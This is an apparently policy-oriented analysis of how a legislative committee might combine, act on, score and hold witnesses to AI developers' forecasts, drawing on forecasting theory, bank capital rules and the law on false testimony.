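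Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each method gives the correct answer. An average is right when the forecasters describe alternative situations, only one of which is real. If a question about "Cambridge" might mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts, the right probability is the average of the answers for the two cities, weighted by how likely each meaning is. The geometric mean of the odds is right when both forecasters are overconfident in a particular way, such as giving odds of 16 to 1 when their evidence supports only 4 to 1.

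Neither method is right when the forecasters have separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a 2024 work on combining expert opinion, shows why with a coin that may be biased to any degree. Two experts each see one flip land heads and put the chance of heads next time at two thirds. The combined estimate should stay at two thirds if they saw the same flip, but rise to three quarters if they saw different flips, because there have then been two heads. The work therefore recommends averaging when the experts' evidence overlaps heavily, and otherwise moving the average further from 50%.

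Any push to a combined forecast should be away from the base rate, not away from 50 percent. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20 percent of days. If several forecasters average 30 percent for tomorrow, they have all seen signs of rain, so the combined forecast should go up. Nobody has a base rate for the arrival of powerful AI, and Anthropic and Greenblatt share much of their public evidence, so an adviser should leave their combined forecast unchanged.

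People who study forecasting still disagree about how to combine forecasts by default. Taking the geometric mean of the odds and then making the result more extreme has done well on large sets of questions, but *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for a plain average of the probabilities. The choice matters most when one forecaster is nearly certain. If one engineer thinks a dam has a 50 percent chance of failing this year and another thinks one in a trillion, the geometric mean of the odds is about one in a million, while the plain average is 25 percent. Few people would choose to live below that dam, which suggests that one in a million is too low. The plain average gives weight to a credible warning even when another forecaster all but rules it out, but it also lets a witness with an interest in alarm shift the result a lot.

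The weighted average is usually the best way to combine a developer's forecast with an independent critic's. *Average probabilities, not log odds* concerns a reader with no idea which expert to trust, but an adviser who has studied the witness's interests and record has some idea. Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree mainly about whether AI will soon be able to run AI research without people, and only one of them can be right about that. The developer's weight is therefore the chance that its view is right. A weight of a quarter is a judgement, so the adviser should write down the weight and the reasons for it before calculating the result.

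With any method, both probabilities must concern the same event and the same date. If the adviser has already moved the developer's date back to correct for optimism, also giving the developer's forecast a low weight for that reason counts the bias twice.

### When a probability justifies action

Meteorologists use the cost-loss rule to decide whether a forecast is worth acting on. If a measure costs C and prevents a loss of L, acting costs C, while doing nothing costs, on average, L times the probability of the loss. Acting is therefore cheaper whenever that probability exceeds C divided by L.

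If the possible loss is $50 billion, a measure that costs $2 billion is worth adopting when the probability of that loss is above 4 percent. Every estimate above exceeds 4 percent, including the critic's 6 percent, so the committee does not need to settle how much weight to give the developer's forecast. A measure that costs $15 billion needs a probability above 30 percent. The developer's 50 percent is high enough, but the estimates of 6, 17, 20 and 28 percent are not. The committee would have to give the developer's forecast a weight of about 55 percent before the measure was worth adopting.

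New evidence could change that result. By Greenblatt's reasoning, the events of 2026 put his estimate between 6 and 15 percent. At 15 percent, the plain average rises to about 33 percent and passes, but the geometric mean of the odds gives just under 30 percent and fails, as does the quarter weight, at 24 percent. When the answer depends on the method, staff should look for better evidence instead of defending a formula.

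The rule also assumes that the measure would prevent the whole loss and that the probability refers to the loss itself. If the $2 billion measure would prevent only half the loss, its threshold doubles from 4 to 8 percent, and the critic's estimate no longer meets it. Anthropic and Greenblatt were forecasting the arrival of powerful AI, which might do no harm. If powerful AI would lead to a $50 billion loss in one case out of five, the 17 percent estimate becomes a 3.4 percent probability of that loss, which is below even the $2 billion measure's 4 percent threshold.

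The cost estimate may need correcting as well. If the $15 billion figure comes from a company that opposes the measure, the adviser should try half that amount. The threshold then falls to 15 percent, and the estimates of 17, 20 and 28 percent all exceed it. In this case, the doubtful cost forecast affects the decision more than the method of combining the probabilities does.

HM Treasury warns against rejecting a proposal only because its benefits fall below a fixed multiple of its costs, since some effects, such as AI's effects on national security and public trust, have no price. Members can still use the rule to see what they would have to believe about the unpriced effects to justify their vote.

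### Measures that wait for evidence

Besides acting now or doing nothing, a committee can pass a measure that takes effect only if a stated event, known as a trigger, occurs.

American unemployment insurance has worked this way since a 1970 law. Workers who have used up their regular benefits can receive up to 13 more weeks when unemployment in their state rises far enough. Under the basic trigger, the share of insured workers claiming benefits must reach 5 percent over 13 weeks and be at least 20 percent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. The extra benefits can then start without anyone forecasting a recession or winning a vote during one. But a trigger can also fail. After the 2008 recession, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer 20 percent above previous years, and the extra benefits were about to stop in states that still had very few jobs.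 In 2010 Congress let states compare with three earlier years instead of two.

The same method gives the value of waiting. Suppose the committee can spend $1 billion on preparation now and the other $14 billion only if a warning sign appears. The sign appears in time in 90 percent of cases where the $50 billion loss is coming, and appears falsely in 10 percent of cases where it is not. The table gives the average total cost of each policy, including losses, in billions of dollars.

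| Probability of the loss | Do nothing | Act now | Prepare, then wait for the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3.0 | 15 | 3.4 |
| 17% | 8.5 | 15 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 15 | 5.6 |
| 28% | 14.0 | 15 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 15 | 10.5 |

The trigger is the cheapest policy under every estimate except the critic's, under which it costs only $0.4 billion more than doing nothing. Members who disagree completely about the developer's forecast could therefore vote for the same bill.

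The advantage shrinks quickly if the sign often comes late. If it appears in time in only 45 percent of cases, the cost at a probability of 20 percent rises from $5.6 billion to $8.9 billion, nearly as much as doing nothing. HM Treasury calls the study of such flexibility real options analysis, and cautions that the probabilities this method requires can make its results look more accurate than they are. The 90 and 10 percent above are invented, and a committee would have to ask forecasters for real estimates.

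Timing is the main difficulty with AI. A bill might take effect once AI leads half of a company's research. At Anthropic, that share was 26 percent in August 2026. It would reach half in February 2027 if it grew in a straight line, but in October 2026 if it followed an S-shaped curve, before a bill drafted in August was likely to become law. The committee should therefore set the trigger well below the level that worries it, and the agency that must act on the trigger should have its staff and legal powers beforehand.

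The developer should not control the measurement either. Anthropic wrote the trigger for stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and also judged whether to apply them. A trigger written into law would give developers the same reason to bias their results that banks had under capital rules. An outside tester with a right to the data would make that harder. If a developer refuses access, the law could treat the trigger as met.

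### When the loss would be a catastrophe

The cost-loss rule works badly when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss is $50 trillion instead of $50 billion, the threshold for the $15 billion measure falls from 30 percent to 0.03 percent. Almost any forecast will exceed that threshold, whether it comes from a careful scientist or a witness who made it up. A company opposing the measure can use the same argument by claiming that it might delay a cure for cancer or let a hostile country build powerful AI first, and putting an equally large value on that loss. The rule would then support both passing the bill and rejecting it.

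Legislators can respond by asking how much a measure would lower the probability, which witnesses discuss far less often than the probability itself. A measure that cuts the chance of a $50 trillion loss from 10 percent to 9.9 percent is worth $50 billion. If it doesn't lower the chance, it is worth nothing, however high the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's biology specialists, for example, forecast that two safeguards would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent. If such an epidemic cost $1 trillion, the two safeguards would be worth about $8.5 billion a year.

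Comparing measures with each other also avoids putting a money value on a catastrophe. If two measures each cost $5 billion, and one lowers the risk by a percentage point while the other lowers it by a tenth of a point, the first is better value whether the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or $50 trillion. HM Treasury uses this approach, called cost-effectiveness analysis, for benefits that nobody can express in money. It does not settle how much the committee should spend in total, which remains a political judgement.

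A government may also have reason to act below the threshold. As Park notes in a different context, an expected value is the average result of making the same decision many times. A government can average its losses over hundreds of roads, but not over a disaster that it would not survive. Flyvbjerg's city with one tramway has the same problem on a smaller scale, and it budgets for the 80 percent case because it cannot afford the overrun. A committee could decide in advance to pay more than the rule suggests for protection against irreversible losses. It should then apply the same standard to the irreversible harms that opponents of the bill describe, if the opponents have evidence for those harms.

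A law that takes effect after the first serious accident may be a sensible response to self-driving cars, because it can still protect people from later cars. It is useless if the first accident is the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent. In that case, the law's trigger has to be something earlier and harmless, such as a test result, and the committee has to accept that it will sometimes act on a false alarm.

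## Scoring forecasts after the event

Once a forecast's date has passed, committee staff can score it and use the result the next time the same witness appears. Counting only hits and misses ignores how sure the witness was. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this method cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of 50 percent, so a witness who gave an event a 51 percent chance gets the same mark as one who gave it 99 percent.

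### Scores that reward honesty

A committee could score a witness by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, but this rewards exaggeration. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a forecaster believes there is a 70 percent chance of sun, 20 percent of cloud and 10 percent of rain. If she reports those beliefs, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, but if she claims to be certain of sun, she can expect 0.7.

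Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, observed that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes the temptation to do this. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version added the errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores are twice as large as those most people use now.

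Suppose a witness believes the probability is p but tells the committee q. The event happens with probability p, giving a penalty of (1 − q)², and otherwise the penalty is q². The average penalty the witness should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The left side is the formula in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) with the sign reversed. On the right, the witness cannot change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only if q equals p. The witness therefore minimizes the expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. A witness who believes the probability is 60 percent expects a penalty of 0.24 for stating 60 percent and 0.33 for stating 90 percent.

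The logarithmic score has the same property. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the witness gave to what happened, and lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The two scores differ most on rare events. If a disaster happens after one witness put its chance at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A witness who said the chance was zero gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

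The Brier score is easier to explain and suits most testimony, while the logarithmic score is better for forecasts of rare harm. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that such scores can rank imperfect forecasters in different orders, no matter how much data there is, so the committee should choose its score before it sees any results.

Both scores encourage honesty only in a witness who cares about the score. Overstating a probability by 30 points worsens the Brier score by an average of 0.09 several years later, and a company may accept that penalty to win a vote now. Scoring therefore works only if committees check a witness's record before hearing the next forecast.

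### What one result can show

Greenblatt interpreted Anthropic's forecast as a 50 percent chance of powerful AI by 1 July 2027. His own estimate was 6 percent. The table shows how both forecasts will score.

| Outcome | Brier score for 50% | Brier score for 6% | Logarithmic score for 50% | Logarithmic score for 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | 0.25 | 0.0036 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| It happens | 0.25 | 0.8836 | 0.69 | 2.81 |

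A forecast of 50 percent gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so one event can never make it look very good or very bad. One event also cannot prove a forecast of 6 percent or 50 percent wrong, because events with a 6 percent chance happen about once in 17 times, and events with a 50 percent chance fail to happen half the time.

One result can still change how much weight an adviser gives each view. The probability that powerful AI does not arrive is 94 percent on Greenblatt's view and 50 percent on the other, so that result is almost twice as likely on his view. The arrival of powerful AI is more than eight times as likely on the other view. An adviser who had given the other view a weight of one quarter should lower it to about 15 percent if powerful AI does not arrive and raise it to about 74 percent if it does. The forecasters' logarithmic scores contain the same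 information, because the difference between them is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result.

### Why ten forecasts are too few

Suppose a well-calibrated witness makes ten independent forecasts, each at 80 percent. On average eight come true, but seven or fewer do about a third of the time, and five or fewer about 3 percent of the time. A committee that became suspicious when only seven of ten forecasts came true would often suspect a good forecaster.

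If it waits for five or fewer, it will miss most bad ones. The table gives the chance of setting off the alarm for the well-calibrated witness and for an overconfident one, whose "80 percent" events happen 60 percent of the time.

| | 10 forecasts, alarm at 5 or fewer correct | 50 forecasts, alarm at 34 or fewer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated witness | 3% | 3% |
| Overconfident witness | 37% | 90% |

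Ten forecasts are too few to tell these witnesses apart, but fifty are enough. Only a handful of AI companies' well-known forecasts to Congress have a clear result, and they come from several companies. No committee can yet judge any one developer this way. A committee could build a record faster by asking each witness for ten forecasts that can be checked within a year.

A long record also shows how to correct a forecaster's estimates. Brier compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time. An adviser who knew this would have read their "80 percent" as closer to 50.

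### Forecasts that fail together

The 3 percent figure assumes that the ten forecasts are independent. If all ten depend on one assumption, such as AI continuing to improve at its current pace, they may all come true or all fail. In that extreme case a well-calibrated witness gets all ten wrong 20 percent of the time.

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined value-at-risk forecasts from five large American banks. Each forecast gave a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 percent of days. Over the whole period, which began in the early 2000s, losses at four of the banks exceeded the forecasts at a rate not significantly different from 1 percent. But almost all of those days fell in the financial crisis that began in June 2007. A supervisor who looked only at the average rate would have approved of those four banks' forecasts, even though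 they failed during the crisis, when they mattered.

Errors in a developer's forecasts of powerful AI, electricity demand and job losses probably also share a cause, since slower AI progress than expected would make all three forecasts too high. Staff should group such forecasts, average the scores within each group and count the group as one result.

### Scoring dates and ranges

When a witness forecasts a date, staff can ask how likely the event is to happen by each of several deadlines, and then score each answer. In this invented example, the system arrives in mid-2029.

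| Deadline | Developer's forecast | Critic's forecast | Had it arrived? | Developer's score | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 20% | 5% | No | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| End of 2028 | 50% | 10% | No | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 80% | 30% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Average | | | | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The critic scored better until the system arrived, but the developer scored better overall. The committee also gets its first result at the end of 2027, whether or not the system has appeared. With many closely spaced deadlines, this method becomes the continuous ranked probability score, which meteorologists use for quantities such as temperature. If a witness names a single date and admits no uncertainty, that score is the size of the error, so a forecast that is off by two years gets a score of two years.

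For a quantity such as electricity demand, a witness can give a range and say how likely it is to contain the true figure. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend a score equal to the width of the range plus a penalty if the true figure falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For an 80 percent range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the true figure and the nearest end of the range. Suppose one company gives an 80 percent range of 40 to 60 gigawatts and another gives 20 to 100. If demand turns out to be 50 gigawatts, the first company scores 20 and the second 80. If demand is 70 gigawatts, the first scores 120 and the second still scores 80.

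| Actual demand | Score for 40 to 60 | Score for 20 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 gigawatts | 20 | 80 |
| 65 gigawatts | 20 + 50 = 70 | 80 |
| 70 gigawatts | 20 + 100 = 120 | 80 |

A narrow range scores better than a wide one even when it misses slightly, but much worse when it misses by more. A company therefore gains nothing by giving a range so wide that it is always right, or so narrow that it only sounds expert.

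### Public registers and their weaknesses

Several people already keep public lists of AI forecasts and grade them. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It never edits a forecast after publication, and it publishes a reason for every verdict. But the forecasters grade their own work, and the partial category gives them a lot of discretion. Of the ten forecasts made in 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits, so the hit rate is 20 percent, or 45 percent if partial hits get half credit. The forecasts also have no probabilities attached, and many concerned unlikely events, so the overall hit rate of 48 percent could be excellent or poor.

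AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades other people's forecasts. By September it had listed 11, of which five were settled and one had come true. It collects the "loudest" predictions, so this low rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. It also writes its own grading criteria. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. The ledger marked this wrong because the number of American radiologists had grown by 17 percent. That is good evidence against his advice, but employment can grow even if AI reads scans better than people do. The ledger also lists one of Elon Musk's forecasts, and the AI models it uses to check its verdicts include Grok, which Musk's AI company makes.

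Criteria written after the event cause similar trouble. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code "False in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. Her reading may be sensible, but Amodei had not agreed to it and could fairly propose another. Taylor acknowledges that her list is a convenience sample and that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect more from AI.

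Even careful graders can make arithmetic mistakes when scoring forecasts. WorldMonitor (2026), whose software forecasts world events, published scores for 32 forecasts in July and withdrew the scores in October after an audit found scoring errors.

### How a committee could keep a register

| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every statement about the future from the hearing | Committee staff | Within a week |
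| Write the resolution criteria | Staff, with the witness free to propose changes | Within 30 days |
| Record an independent forecast on the same question | Staff | The same day the criteria become final |
| Judge the outcome | Three outsiders: one chosen by the chair, one by the senior opposition member, one by those two judges | Within 30 days of the deadline |
| Decide an appeal | Someone who took no part in the verdict | Within 60 days of the verdict |
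| Publish all scores and any corrections | Staff | Once a year |

Staff should write the criteria because a witness could make their own easy to meet. But the witness must have a chance to object before the outcome is known, as Anthropic could have done when Greenblatt published his test for powerful AI. If the witness does not reply, the staff version stands and the register notes that the witness never agreed to it.

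The judges should decide only whether the evidence meets the written criteria. A witness may appeal if the judges misread the criteria or relied on a wrong fact, but not on the ground that the forecast was broadly right. If something happens that the criteria don't cover, the judges should void the forecast and explain why. They should not award partial credit. Staff can avoid many such cases by splitting a two-part forecast into two entries, such as Altman's prediction that AI would remove some jobs and create better ones.

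Some forecasts will need a provisional verdict before their deadline. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known essay that predicted AGI by 2027, states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. The judges could do the same, which would make it harder for them to defend a mistake. Provisional verdicts should not count towards a witness's score.

The independent forecast provides a baseline for judging the witness's score. Brier's first ten rain forecasts, for example, scored 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on 30 percent of those occasions, and forecasting 30 percent every time would have scored 0.21. Staff should report the difference between the witness's score and the independent one. Meteorologists often divide that difference by the baseline score, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that this can bring back the incentive to forecast dishonestly,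 especially when there are few forecasts.

Forecasting scores are comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* makes this objection to ForecastBench, the test on which AI systems recently matched superforecasters, because the newer systems and the superforecasters answered no questions in common. The firm's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty, as Epoch AI describes, but that adjustment is an estimate. A committee can avoid the problem by asking every witness at a hearing the same questions.

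Clark's statement that there is at least a 60 percent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 would make a good first entry. If staff and Clark agreed to treat this as exactly 60 percent, the forecast would score 0.16 if the event happened and 0.36 if it did not.

### How bank supervisors attach consequences

Bank supervisors require banks with poor forecasting records to hold more capital. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, an international standard, a bank compares each day's trading result with its value-at-risk forecast. Supervisors count the days when losses exceeded the forecast over 250 trading days, about a year, and multiply the bank's capital requirement by a factor that depends on the count. The American version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), applies larger factors to an older measure of risk, but the factors rise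 by almost the same percentages.

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Basel multiplier | US multiplier | Increase in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 3.00 | None |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 3.40 | 13% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 3.50 | 17% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 3.65 | 22% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 3.75 | 25% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 3.85 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 4.00 | 33% |

Under the American rule, a bank that needed $474 million of capital against its trading risk would need $537 million after a fifth breach and $632 million after a tenth. At ten or more breaches, supervisors may also bar the bank from using its model.

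The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. An accurate model will produce five or more breaches by chance in 10.8 percent of years, so failing every bank with five or more would reject many accurate models. Raising the limit to seven cuts that figure to 1.4 percent, but then a model whose losses exceed the forecast three times as often as they should passes 37.5 percent of the time. No single limit keeps both errors low, even with 250 results. The committee therefore treats the amber zone as a reason to ask the bank for more information as well as more capital.

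A legislature could copy this for AI events that happen often enough to count. For example, a law could require a developer to forecast each week the most forbidden actions its agents will take, with 95 percent confidence, and have an outside body count the actual number. If the Basel method were applied to 52 weeks, the amber zone would start at five weeks above the forecast and the red zone at ten. The penalty could be more frequent outside testing instead of extra capital. The method is useless for a catastrophe that may happen once. It also should not apply to opinions given at a hearing, because a witness who faces a penalty for an honest mistake will stop giving opinions.

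The Basel test also counts errors in one direction only. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found that Canada's six largest banks had two breaches in 7,354 trading days, when accurate forecasts would have produced about 74. The test was meant to catch banks that under-report their risk, so a bank that greatly overstates it passes. An AI rule that penalised only understated harm would encourage developers to overstate it. The Brier score penalises errors in both directions.

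### If witnesses become vague or silent

A company's lawyers may respond to a forecast register by removing every number from its testimony. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous website, labels vague claims "Unfalsifiable" and does not score them. A committee could publish the share of each witness's forecasts that get that label. The Basel rules are stricter and count any day without a forecast as a breach, but they can do this because banks have a legal duty to forecast.

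A company that declines to give a forecast may also be doing so honestly. In 2017, GM and Toyota declined to give Congress a date for driverless cars, which was wiser than giving one, as Volvo did. The committee should therefore make it easy for witnesses to express doubt. A witness who gives a 10 percent chance by 2028 and a 60 percent chance by 2040 expresses great uncertainty in a form that staff can score. If a witness still refuses to give a forecast, members can use the independent one recorded in the register. This gives companies with better information a reason to provide their own.

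### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning may look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a witness says there is a 30 percent chance of a serious AI accident within two years. Congress passes a safety law and no accident happens. The witness's forecast gets a worse Brier score (0.09) than a rival's forecast of 5 percent (0.0025), even if the law prevented the accident.

A witness should give two probabilities for an event, one if the law passes and one if it does not. The register's judges should score the forecast whose condition came true and void the other. For example, a witness might give 30 percent without the law and 5 percent with it. If the law passes and the event does not happen, the witness's Brier score is 0.0025, the same as that of a rival who forecast 5 percent.

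A forecast of what will happen without a law cannot be scored directly if the law passes, so supporters may be tempted to exaggerate the danger of doing nothing. Opponents may be tempted to exaggerate the harm the law would cause, since that forecast cannot be scored if the law fails. Uncertainty about the vote discourages some exaggeration, but a witness who expects to win has little reason to hold back. Staff can sometimes test the unscored forecast elsewhere, for instance by comparing states that passed a law with states that did not, though the states may differ in other ways. They can also ask for a forecast of something the law will not affect, such as what a model can do without its safeguards.

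## Getting testimony corrected and updated

Witnesses sometimes change their minds about a forecast long before the date it covers. American law punishes lying to Congress, but it does not require private witnesses to tell a committee when an honest forecast is out of date.

### What Congress requires

Any committee can put a witness under oath, and some do so routinely. Blumenthal swore Altman in before his 2023 testimony. A sworn witness who wilfully states something material that they do not believe commits perjury and can go to prison for up to five years. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) describes four general federal statutes on giving the government false information, including the one on perjury. Another, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, has the same maximum sentence and applies even without an oath.

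In Congress, section 1001, the federal false-statements law, applies only to administrative matters, a committee's "investigation or review", and documents that a law or rule requires people to submit. A hearing on the merits of a bill may not count as an investigation or review. But House rules require witnesses to submit a written statement, so section 1001 probably covers a House witness's prepared text.

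The perjury statute also does not cover answers that are true but unhelpful. In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Samuel Bronston, a film producer. A lawyer had asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Court thought the lawyer should have asked again. A legislator who asks for a date and is told only what "could" happen should also ask again.

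Prosecutors have used these laws for statements about the past. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to telling two congressional committees that work on a Moscow property deal had ended in January 2016, though it had continued for months. Documents could prove that date wrong, but no document could have disproved, in June 2025, a forecast that powerful AI would be buildable by early 2027.

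The House's Truth in Testimony rule requires witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal contracts and grants, related payments from foreign governments, and whether they are an officer of an organisation with an interest in the subject (Congressional Research Service, 2025). An AI executive can comply without mentioning shares whose value depends on the forecast. The Senate has no equivalent rule that covers all its committees.

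A witness cannot revise a forecast by editing the hearing transcript. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice* (2024) allows only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to members' floor speeches, and House committees apply the same limit to hearings. This stops witnesses from quietly rewriting what they said, but a witness whose forecast has changed must send a separate letter. The committee then decides whether to print the letter, because under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* each committee "may" print the testimony and other material from its hearings.

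Letters correcting testimony can work. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the National Security Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. In June, after Edward Snowden's leaks, Clapper wrote to the committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous". But newspapers had already exposed the error, and a company whose private forecast has changed is under much less pressure to correct its testimony.

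Questions for the record are the usual way to follow up, but answering is voluntary unless the committee issues a subpoena. Members of the minority party cannot issue one, as Stanciuc pointed out about the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026.

### Why honest forecasts escape

Under the perjury statute, a forecast that turns out wrong is not perjury if the witness believed it. A prosecutor would need evidence that the witness believed something else at the time, such as an email in which the witness gave colleagues a different date.

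The Supreme Court worked through the same problem for investors in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and investors argued that the statement had been false. The Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It can still create liability in three ways:

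- The speaker did not hold the opinion.
- The opinion contained a false fact. In the Court's example, a company says it believes its televisions have the best resolution because it uses a technology its competitors lack, when they have it too.
- The speaker left out facts about the basis for the opinion, and the omission misled a reasonable reader. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never asked a lawyer.

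*Omnicare* does not apply to testimony, but its three tests make good questions for a witness. A member could ask whether the witness personally holds the forecast, which facts it depends on, and whether anyone at the company has done a calculation that contradicts it. The answers would describe present or past facts, so a false answer could be a crime even though a wrong forecast is not.

### Correcting and updating in securities law

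American securities law protects forecasts more than statements of fact. Since 1995, a listed company has had a defence against private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Investors can also lose if they cannot prove the speaker knew the statement was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour, so it does not protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus, although courts may still consider the prospectus's warnings.

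Courts distinguish a duty to correct from a duty to update. Suppose a company announces in March that customers have contracted for 2 gigawatts of its data centre capacity and that it expects 3 gigawatts by next year. In April it discovers that it counted one contract twice, so the March figure was wrong when the company gave it. In June a customer goes bankrupt, and 3 gigawatts is no longer realistic. Courts generally accept that the company must correct the March figure, but they disagree about whether it must update the forecast. Of the federal appeals courts, the one in Chicago found no duty to update in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), while the one in Philadelphia has accepted a narrow duty when something fundamental changes. The 1995 safe harbour law imposes no duty to update.

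Investors manage without a general duty on companies to update their forecasts because listed companies must publish regular reports, which tend to show when a forecast has become badly wrong. A congressional committee gets no such reports after a witness testifies, and the forecast stays unchanged in the printed hearing.

### The British Parliament

House of Commons committees can also put witnesses under oath but rarely do. Misleading a committee is contempt of the House even when the witness is not under oath, but the penalty is weak. In 2009 Colin Myler, the editor of the News of the World, and Tom Crone, its lawyer, gave evidence to a committee about phone hacking at the paper. The committee decided in 2012 that they had misled it, and in 2016 the House formally admonished them. Both men disputed the finding. The process took seven years, and they faced no penalty beyond the damage to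 their reputations.

The British system does better on corrections by ministers. The Ministerial Code requires them to correct any inadvertent error to Parliament "at the earliest opportunity". No equivalent code binds a company's witness, who may correct transcription errors but must send any change of substance as a further note. Like the duty to correct, the ministers' rule covers errors, so a minister could leave a forecast unrevised without breaking the rule if it was reasonable when given.

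### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It is stricter than the perjury statute because an honest but careless forecast can break it.

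SB 53's ban on misstating catastrophic risk covers few of the forecasts that developers give legislatures. The law defines this as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Forecasts about jobs, electricity or the arrival of powerful AI fall outside the ban, and a warning about AI in general may too. The law bans a developer from exaggerating its own catastrophic risk as well as from playing it down.

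The law does not limit the ban to particular audiences, so as written it covers testimony. A company would probably argue that the First Amendment protects what it tells a legislature. Only the state attorney general can sue, only large developers face penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for forecasts from developers of the most advanced models. Signatories sort dangerous capabilities into tiers and estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model beyond the highest tier they have already reached. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties. They also review their whole safety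 framework at least once a year, so an old estimate should come up for reconsideration.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. But the code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers, including for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request. Legislators may not see the estimates, because they go to the Commission's AI Office and the public may see only a summary of the framework that leaves them out. An American committee could ask each signatory for the estimate it gave the AI Office, and a company that had just given the committee a vaguer one would find it awkward to refuse.

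### Clark's written answers

Clark's answers of 10 September 2025 show how questions for the record can fail to address a forecast. Representatives Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens had sent seven questions between them, but neither asked when very powerful AI would arrive or how likely that was. Clark said he expected it in 2026 or 2027 only at the end of a reply about loopholes in export controls, and he gave no probability.

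The same document contains a correction that a reader could easily overlook. Stevens's first question assumed that American models such as Claude "consistently refuse" requests about biological weapons. Without saying the premise was wrong, Clark replied with test results in which two Claude 4 models refused only about half of such requests, though still far more than DeepSeek's model.

Clark also did not mention that in July Anthropic had moved its date for needing 50 gigawatts from 2027 to 2028. Stevens's last question mentioned outdated energy infrastructure as a barrier, but Clark answered only about procurement. He was not obliged to do more. If the committee had asked whether any date or figure in his testimony had changed, he would have had to give the new date or leave a direct question unanswered.

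### Kokotajlo's forecast

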